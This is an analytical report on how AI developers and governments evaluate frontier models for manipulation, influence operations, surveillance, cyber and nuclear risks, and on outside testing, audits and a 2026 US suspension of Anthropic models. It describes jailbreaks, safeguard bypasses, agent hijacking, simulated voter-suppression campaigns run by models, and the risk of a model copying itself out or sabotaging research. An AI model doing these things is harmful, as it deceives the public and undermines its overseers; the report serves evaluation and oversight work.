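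Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels the threshold exploratory. It introduced lower warning levels for CBRN weapons and for AI that might escape human control, but not for manipulation.

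Both companies regard manipulation as a harm that develops slowly. Google gives this as a reason for not requiring stronger protection against model theft, but it keeps its threshold for manipulation.

Google's threshold concerns beliefs that change "over the course of interactions with the model", which describes a person talking to a chatbot. A test built closely around this wording would miss propaganda that an operator generates with AI and posts for others to read or hear, such as the fake recording that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election.

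Surveillance falls outside both OpenAI's definition, which covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate opinion, and Google's, which covers changes in belief and behaviour. A police force could use a model to sort through dissidents' messages without persuading anyone. Anthropic does at least test for this. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, it mentions a set of simulated conversations about tracking and surveillance. It found that Sonnet 5 raised concerns about a user's purpose earlier than previous models did, for instance by asking what a requested tool was for. This shows how the model responds to a suspicious request, but not how much it could help a security service if it complied.

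### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

Before releasing Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could run an influence operation on their own. It described the results in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). With safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

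In one scenario, the model had to run a fake grassroots campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to find divisions within a country's population and inflame them with messages tailored to each group. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives the scores for model versions that do not refuse requests. Each score is the average share of 70 success criteria that a model met.

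| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | 50.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | 44.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | 37.9% |

The last column, which is not in the summary, helps explain Anthropic's public statement. The statement names only the two newer models as meeting more than half of the criteria, but Opus 4.6 also did so for voter suppression. The statement therefore makes sense only if "more than half" refers to both scenarios together. On that reading, Mythos Preview exceeded half by less than one percentage point. Readers of the public post might have assumed a much larger difference between generations.

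The share of criteria a model meets is also hard to translate into a level of danger. A model that wrote every message but could not operate the fake accounts might score well and still be unable to run a campaign. Anthropic identified such weaknesses in Mythos Preview, including in managing fake personas and networks and coordinating the delivery of content. According to the summary, outside evaluators agreed. This description of the model's weaknesses is more useful than the percentages.

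Anthropic also tests whether ordinary users can get its models to help with election abuse. It used 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material, and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. The model responded appropriately in 94 per cent of longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations. If each conversation had an independent 6 per cent chance of failure, an operator who tried ten would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions to its released models, which should lower the risk.

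Anthropic does not say which languages the 600 prompts were in. This would be useful to know, because Boulanin and colleagues cite research in which people got around a model's safeguards by writing in languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. For another test in the same post, of whether its models treat the political left and right even-handedly, Anthropic published the method and data so that others could repeat the work. It could do something similar for at least a sample of the election requests, since most people can already imagine how to ask for a false story about a candidate.

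Anthropic kept using the campaign test and updated it. In its report on Claude Opus 5, it judged that the version without refusals was well below what an autonomous operation would need. But according to its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range that the company associates with its "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". Anthropic's voluntary policy has no such threshold, so the threshold presumably belongs to the separate framework the company uses to comply with Californian and European law.

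Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. The second reason is sound, since a simulated voter may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. But a model that has reached the top of a test may be more capable than its score suggests, so saturation is no reason to think the model is safe. When a biological test left similar doubt about whether a model could help a novice, Anthropic assumed that it could and applied stronger safeguards.

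### What an odds ratio of 3.6 means

Google DeepMind ran experiments with people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that, when the company introduced its manipulation threshold, a representative said it had developed new tests with human participants. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 per cent of people change their minds without AI, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.6 gives 0.9, which is a probability of 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47 per cent. That is more than double the original share, but less than the 72 per cent that multiplying the share itself by 3.6 would give.

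The same ratio can describe very different effects, depending on how many people would have changed their minds anyway:

| Change their minds without AI | Change their minds at 3.6 times the odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 5 points |
| 20% | 47% | 27 points |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points |

To interpret Google DeepMind's figure, a reader therefore needs to know the share in the comparison group, the topics, the length of the conversations and what counted as a change of mind. The figure is also a maximum. If researchers measure many outcomes and report the largest, that result will tend to be partly due to luck, and a typical one might be much smaller. The reader also cannot tell how close 3.6 is to the danger level, because Google's threshold contains no number.

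Even so, Google DeepMind measured whether people responded, which no simulated campaign can do. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 and Meta's on Muse Spark contained neither a simulated influence campaign nor an experiment on manipulation. So of four leading developers, two published no such tests in the first half of 2026, and the other two used methods whose results can't be compared.

### What independent experiments add

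Researchers outside the companies have shown that such experiments can be done on a large scale. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

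Removing a model's refusals does not make it as persuasive as it could be, which affects what companies should disclose about elicitation. If a company tests only a standard version with simple instructions, an operator who can retrain an openly available model might achieve a considerably larger effect than the company measured.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81 per cent higher than against a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. The much larger British study is better evidence on this point, but the two studies used different formats and models.

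An increase of 81 per cent is an odds ratio of 1.81, about half of Google DeepMind's 3.6. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a person who was also trying to persuade, which is a harder standard than having no AI, so the ratios do not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is twice as persuasive as GPT-4.

Experiments close to real elections found shifts that were smaller than a ratio of 3.6 might suggest, but not trivial. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about ten points. Smaller shifts can decide a close election, but the participants had agreed to talk to an AI about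 politics, whereas a campaign would first have to get people's attention.

### Misuse that companies caught

Only records of actual misuse show what political operators do with these models. OpenAI regularly publishes reports of such misuse, and the Future of Life Institute counted this among the company's strengths in its July 2026 index. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also publish their own reports.

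The companies describe their detection methods only in outline. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag suspicious conversations and a team to investigate coordinated abuse. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, tips from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its own platform. The companies have good reason not to publish the exact warning signs, since operators would avoid them. But neither description includes an estimate of how much misuse goes unnoticed.

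OpenAI has used the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company, to judge how far an operation got. The scale runs from one, for activity that stays within a single community on one platform, to six, for an operation that prompts a policy response or a call for violence. OpenAI rated none of the five cases in *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) higher than two. These ratings are reassuring about how far the material spread, but the scale does not measure whether anyone who saw the material believed it, which is what the persuasion experiments measure.

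Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients. Claude wrote content for the accounts and decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. No post went viral, but Anthropic thought the operators wanted to build lasting relationships more than to go viral. A scale based on how far content spreads would probably underrate an operation like this.

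Google's and Microsoft's counts of misuse are easy to misread. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) attributed three quarters of known influence operators' use of Gemini to Iranian groups. This could mean that Iran was the most active country, that its operators preferred Gemini, or that Google was better at recognising them. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as a year earlier. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

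Detected cases cannot establish the rate of misuse because nobody knows how many cases the companies missed. Suppose a company reports ten operations. If it caught half of all operations, there were 20, but if it caught one in fifty, there were 500. A company with poor monitoring would report fewer cases and might look safer than a more careful competitor. Even a perfect record would cover only the company's own services and would miss misuse of openly available models, which anyone can run on private computers.

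These reports also contain the best public evidence on surveillance, which SIPRI's question covers but the companies' thresholds do not. In February 2025 OpenAI described users who had asked ChatGPT for help with sales material and code for a surveillance tool. The users claimed that the tool monitored social media for protests in Western countries and reported them to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool seemed to run on another company's model, so OpenAI learned of it only through these requests.

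### Where the evidence conflicts

In both the simulated campaigns and the misuse reports, writing propaganda was easier than getting it to an audience. Mythos Preview struggled to manage networks of fake accounts, and the five operations in OpenAI's 2024 report rarely reached a real audience. Experiments can still find a clear effect on opinion, even though most known operations achieve little, because researchers supply the audience.

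But the service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had already used an older and weaker Claude model to coordinate more than 100 accounts. Its operators had built software to carry out the model's decisions, and people ran the business. The April 2026 test measured how much a model could do with little human help, but most political operators have staff, so this is the wrong thing to measure for them. A test of how much work a model saves a small team, similar to the uplift trials used for biological weapons, would match the known cases better.

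The evidence on refusals also conflicts. Anthropic's models refused nearly every campaign task when their safeguards were on. In February 2026, however, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later returned for help editing reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. A refusal rate covers only one company's product, and an operator can switch to another.

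That case partly supports OpenAI's argument that monitoring after release is a better defence against manipulation than testing beforehand, since monitoring uncovered an operation that no test of ChatGPT would have revealed. But if monitoring is to replace tests, the public needs evidence that it works, which a list of successes cannot provide. OpenAI could have outside specialists run harmless imitation campaigns through ordinary accounts, without warning its investigators, and publish how many the investigators caught and how long it took. This would give readers a detection rate without revealing which warning signs the investigators look for.

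## Company surveys: reliance on outside experts and governments

Model reports usually name a few outside testers but seldom describe the terms of their work. The survey for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index asked how long testers had access to the model, how much of it they could see, what ties they had to the company and who controlled what they published.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, though Anthropic and Meta left several of the questions on terms blank. The answers are self-reported, and the institute could not verify them. Google DeepMind's reply about Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the problem. Asked whether it had released the exact version it had tested, the company chose the option saying that it had changed the model afterwards and described every change in its documentation, but added that the changes were very minor and that the model card had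 not mentioned them.

### Who tested which model

The table combines the survey answers with what the institute found in the companies' model reports.

| Developer and model | Outside testers and their subjects |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI and SecureBio (biology); CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular (cyberattacks); Gray Swan and FAR.AI (ways around safeguards); Apollo Research (deception by the model) |
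| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI (cyberattacks, and whether the model behaves as intended) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control) |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Irregular (cyberattacks); Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design (biosecurity); Scale AI and HandshakeAI (harmful requests and ways around safeguards); Apollo Research (deception and loss of control) |
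| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral | No public mention |

Z.ai was the only company to state that it had commissioned no outside testing. This is more useful than saying nothing, because the four companies at the bottom of the table may have used outside testers without reporting it.

Google DeepMind did not say which firm covered which subject. Its testers were the only ones in the table to examine political misuse, including radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy. For biological weapons, the index lists no outside organisation that tested Opus 4.7 as a whole, though the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics partnered with Anthropic on one design task.

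Anthropic's reliance on a single named tester also makes its outside testing vulnerable to political decisions. Stan (2026) reported in September that the US government wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute did.

The outside testers that a company lists may not all be independent. One survey question covered tests commissioned from independent organisations, defined as those with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they had commissioned such tests. In its next answer, OpenAI named only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it. METR had not tested GPT-5.5 directly, because it was short of staff time and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment of other risks. CAISI and UK AISI, both government bodies, were therefore the only testers of GPT-5.5 that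 OpenAI described as free of both financial and governance ties.

### Four jobs that outsiders can do

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the institute that they had "worked with" outside experts. The phrase could mean that an outsider wrote a test, ran one, reviewed the company's own results or decided what the results meant, and each of these gives the reader a different kind of assurance.

SecureBio wrote the virology test that several companies use. Having outside experts write the questions gives some assurance that they are good, but a company that runs the test itself still chooses the format, the prompts and the number of attempts. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier format than the one SecureBio later recommended, and the easier format hid the model's improvement.

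An outside tester makes those choices itself, within the limits the company sets. It may also notice problems that the company's staff have dismissed. The news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first considered a set of flaws in one of its AI agents useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts.

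Outside experts can also review a company's internal evaluations independently, by reading the test logs, repeating some of the tests and judging whether they were hard enough to reveal a danger. The Future of Life Institute's index lists this kind of review as "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. This means only that the institute found no sign, in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, that any of them had commissioned such a review for these models.

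Meta came closest, saying that its biosecurity consultants helped with "the interpretation and validation of evaluation results". But the same group also helped with threat models and test design, so some of them may have been checking work they had helped plan. Meta did not say what financial ties it had to them.

The lack of review matters because an outsider who runs a separate test cannot tell whether the company's own tests were sound. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Readers know this only because Anthropic looked for the problem and published the result. A reviewer with access to the logs could also have found it.

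In each of these cases, the company's staff judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, and its executives decide what to do about it. At OpenAI, the leadership can overrule the company's own Safety Advisory Group. Outside testers have no formal power to delay a launch, even if their results are alarming.

### Time and access

OpenAI gave the fullest answers about terms, and Google DeepMind answered most of the same questions.

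| Term | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest access before release | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deepest access | Helpful-only model, and its reasoning if a tester needs it | Model with safety filters off in the tester's subject | Pre-release versions, with full reasoning for one set of tests | Helpful-only model |
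| Payment | Offered to all; some decline | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication of findings | Company must approve details of pre-release tests | Company publishes its own summary | Testers may publish after company review | Not stated |
| Outside tests finished | After broad internal use | Not stated | Not stated | Before broad internal use |

Two to three weeks is enough time to put a fixed set of questions to a model many times, but it is probably too short for most experiments with people. A tester who notices something strange in the last few days also has little time to investigate. No tester had longer than this, and some may have had only days. Readers need to know how long each tester had, because "found no evidence" is a much stronger statement after three weeks of work than after three days.

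OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers but still capped their use. A cap can prevent testers from seeing attacks that rarely succeed. Suppose a model completes an attack once in every 200 tries on average. A tester limited to 100 tries has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed, while a criminal who makes 1,000 tries is almost certain to succeed at least once.

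The survey listed five levels of technical access, from lowest to highest: the ordinary product with its filters on, the model without filters, a helpful-only model, the ability to retrain the model, and direct access to its internal workings. OpenAI and Meta reported the third level (a helpful-only model), and Google DeepMind reported the second (the model without filters). Switching off filters does not remove refusals that the model learned in training, so Google DeepMind's testers may have had more trouble telling whether a model lacked an ability or refused to use it.

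None of the companies reported giving testers either of the two deepest levels of access, although the EU Code of Practice lists access to a model's internal activity as an example of what outside evaluators might need. OpenAI itself did not retrain GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks to see how capable it could become. It told the institute that testing a helpful-only model was appropriate for the kind of misuse it had in mind. That position is reasonable for a model whose weights stay on the company's computers, but not for one that anyone can download and retrain.

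Along with a model, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of the AI models that watch for misuse. OpenAI said that this made it easier for the institute to find weaknesses. Publishing the same material would also help attackers find weaknesses, so sharing it with a government body instead could allow outside testing without that risk.

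Outside testers also have reason to keep their questions secret. If a company stores the questions, it could train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would lose its value. Google DeepMind said that it did not log or keep testers' exchanges with the model unless the testers agreed to share them. OpenAI offers the same on request when it is technically feasible, but said that this is not always the case before a release.

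### Payment and the last word

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and gives them free use of its models for the work. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and says it checks their independence first. Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings, but a small firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset its client. Readers can take this into account only if they know which testers were paid, and OpenAI is the only one of the four companies that gave names.

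OpenAI's outside testers sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their work before a model's release, and they need the company's approval to publish anything from that period. After release, they can test the public version and publish without approval. But the public version refuses dangerous requests, so they cannot use it to repeat work done on a helpful-only model, which does not refuse them. OpenAI therefore has the most control over the results that best show the model's underlying abilities.

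In its own reports, OpenAI publishes either extracts agreed with the outside tester or a summary of the findings. The tester checks the summary for factual accuracy, but OpenAI has the final say on the text. OpenAI pointed out that METR published its own report on one of these assessments and later said OpenAI's review had not led METR to change its conclusions or tone. This is good evidence about that report, but not about findings that were never published.

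Google DeepMind also has the final say over its model cards, and described its accounts of outside work as "high level summaries". Anthropic's testers may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. None of the three companies that answered the question chose the survey's option of promising in advance to print an outsider's report without redactions. Readers of a model report therefore can't tell whether a tester found nothing worrying or the company left out a worrying result.

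Governments sometimes want secrecy as well. OpenAI said that CAISI and UK AISI preferred to keep some of their findings internal. The standards for the US government's new reviews of models' cyber abilities are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Companies also control the release of results when they offer individuals rewards for defeating their safeguards. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single technique that would make GPT-5.5 answer all five biology questions it is meant to refuse. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a comparable discovery. Participants in both programmes sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public learns how well the safeguards held only if the company announces it.

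### Tests that finish after staff have the model

OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had made the model widely available to its own staff. The test results came too late to affect the decision about internal use, though they could still influence the public release. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. It told the institute that internal use itself becomes a risk at that level, because such a model would be better able to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research if it tried to.

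Meta said that its outside tests came before broad internal use. (The Future of Life Institute's summary omits this and describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order.) Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say whether theirs did, so readers cannot tell whether outsiders were checking a model before anyone relied on it or confirming a decision the company had largely made.

OpenAI reported that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside authority when a model exceeds the level of risk at which its own framework forbids release. Google DeepMind said that it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety. Governments have an interest in knowing about such a model even if the public never gets access, because it may still be on the company's computers, where someone could steal it.

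### Why nuclear tests depend on governments

Companies can recruit biologists and hackers to write their tests, but they cannot recruit nuclear weapons experts in the same way because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A company that wrote its own nuclear questions would have to rely on public information, and its staff might not recognise a dangerous answer.

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of getting help from a government. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. During that work, the news site Firstpost reported that they were testing Claude 3 Sonnet and planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings because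 of the nature of the work. In October 2024 President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a product of the partnership, a classifier designed to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. This arrangement let them build and test the classifier without NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic handing over its users'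 conversations.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts in this test, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. The only errors were therefore missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones, so about 73 per cent of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful.

The record of no false alarms therefore comes from the remaining quarter or so of the prompts. If there were 300 prompts in all, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would have a 20 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use, the classifier did raise false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing current affairs. Anthropic disclosed this itself, and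 said that a second system, which looks at several flagged conversations together, had correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

These figures measure how well a detection system works, not how much Claude could have helped someone build a nuclear weapon, which is what the year of red-teaming was meant to find out. The public knows who ran the tests and what safeguard came out of them, but not what the testers asked, what they found or whether the findings affected the release of any model. Some of that has to stay secret, but a one-sentence statement from NNSA on whether the models gave meaningful help would probably reveal very little, and it would provide the kind of attestation that the STREAM standard calls for.

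Relying on one government agency is also risky. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. If the partnership ended, Anthropic could keep the classifier but would have no obvious way to update the knowledge behind it.

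Other companies have disclosed less. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the three companies agreed in 2026 to let CAISI test their models in classified environments. The tests cover risks to national security, which could include nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models run on a supercomputer with a classified network at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. But NNSA (2025) presented this as a way to speed up the laboratory's research, which is different from testing whether the models would help an outsider build a nuclear bomb.

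### The Frontier Model Forum and firms outside it

Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA. In SIPRI's closed-door talks, representatives of major companies called the Forum the most useful place to exchange information with one another. They saw the national AI institutes as formal reporting channels and centres of expertise on matters such as national security.

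A channel like this can spread a good method quickly without showing it to attackers. It can also fund work that no company wants to pay for alone, such as the laboratory trial with novices that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Forum's member companies compete with one another and share an interest in how the public and lawmakers see them. Members may well correct each other's mistakes in private, but readers can't tell when they do.

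The Forum's members are companies that have developed advanced general-purpose models, which leaves out most of the industry. Small and medium-sized firms make up the largest share of AI companies in Europe. Boulanin and colleagues found that these firms typically have little or no money or staff for spotting misuse, while large American companies can hire specialists in biology and chemistry. Representatives of small firms said dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers, which a company without a compliance team could manage.

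This evidence comes from an online roundtable and interviews, and Boulanin and colleagues call part of it anecdotal. It is still plausible, since even Z.ai, a much larger developer, reported no outside testing. The gap matters less for general-purpose chatbots, because few small firms train models as capable as GPT-5.5. It matters more for specialised tools. In a 2022 experiment, researchers used drug-discovery software, the kind of tool a small company might sell, to design toxic molecules.

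A checklist could prompt a small firm to consider who might misuse its product, but the firm would need an outside tester to find out whether the product could design a nerve agent. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that small firms seek help from third parties and that governments build national facilities for independent testing. Until those facilities exist, many small firms asked to be more open about their methods would have none to report.

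### A proposal for audits

Boulanin and colleagues also want companies to make independent evaluation safer and easier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most developed plan for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January. They argue that publishing more will never be enough, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose audits like those investors rely on for company accounts, in which an independent auditor examines the confidential material, checks whether the company's claims are true, compares its practices with agreed standards and publishes a conclusion.

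The auditor would look at the whole company as well as its models. Depending on the audit, the auditor might need to see a model's internal workings and training details, records of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of decisions, and to interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise documents that no outsider may see.

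Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the auditor mostly assesses a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. This matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all advanced AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines risks across the organisation.

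Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. If the best practice today is level 1, every outside assessment in the index still depends largely on the company's honesty.

Several of the proposed rules would change the terms OpenAI described in the survey. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting their new job. The company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. The public might get a redacted version, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full report. Each report would list the conditions under which it remains valid, since a company can change a model within days of an audit.

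Brundage and colleagues acknowledge four obstacles to auditing. Audits could turn into box-ticking. There are too few qualified auditors, and training more in a hurry could lower quality. Companies have weak incentives to submit to an audit. The techniques for the two highest levels do not exist yet. They suggest addressing the first two obstacles by accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

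Brundage and colleagues also worry that companies that choose and pay their own auditors can favour lenient ones. They propose standard contracts to prevent this and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, but they have not settled on one. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models for AI companies and could expect more work if audits became common. This interest does not make the proposal wrong, but companies could fairly ask for evidence that audits would be worth the cost.

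Deciding what an auditor would measure companies against is a harder problem. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, as Illinois will require from 2028. But many frameworks contain no numerical thresholds and make few firm promises, so a company with a weak policy could pass such an audit. To judge whether the company's conclusions about risk were right, the auditor would need standards for good tests, which are at an early stage for biological weapons and barely exist for political manipulation. For nuclear weapons, a private auditor would also need security clearance, and the government would decide what the auditor could say afterwards.

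## Case reports: government testing in the United States in 2026

Before 2026, American companies invited government agencies to test their models but decided for themselves what to release. In June 2026 the US government began to intervene. Within a month it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to hold one back, and ordered agencies to set up a review process. It has kept the rules of that process secret. Officials gained earlier and deeper access to the most advanced models, but the public learned little about how officials judged those models.

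### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked most requests that looked like hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of tasks. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had approved the release.

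On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering the company to stop exporting both models and to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers.

Freifeld saw a copy of the letter. Lutnick gave as his reason an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models or get hold of them. He did not explain which military uses he had in mind, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

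The Commerce Department sends letters like this privately to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. It had often used them to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but never on this scale, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company had to work out which finding had alarmed them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the alarm to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

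Anthropic thought this was a minor weakness. It gave the same tasks to less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the technique gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had not responded seriously. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. Outsiders could not determine who was right because Anthropic published only a summary of its comparison and the government did not publish its evidence.

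Congress did not learn much more. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including requests for an explanation of the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, the names of the bodies that prepared them, and the results of any tests of other models against the same standard.

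In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, without a review by other departments, which he said the law did not require. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he replied that this was the job of another part of the department and mentioned CAISI. In the answers reported, he did not explain how that office had assessed the risks.

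### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that suitable safeguards were in place. Axios, which saw the letter, could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

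Four days later he withdrew the order completely. In the letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. He said publicly that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which is not a standard that another company could use to test its own model.

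Anthropic gave a more technical explanation. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Because an attacker can keep trying after a refusal, the risk depends on what the model reveals when the classifier fails. Anthropic says that this information would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, but gives no examples or test results.

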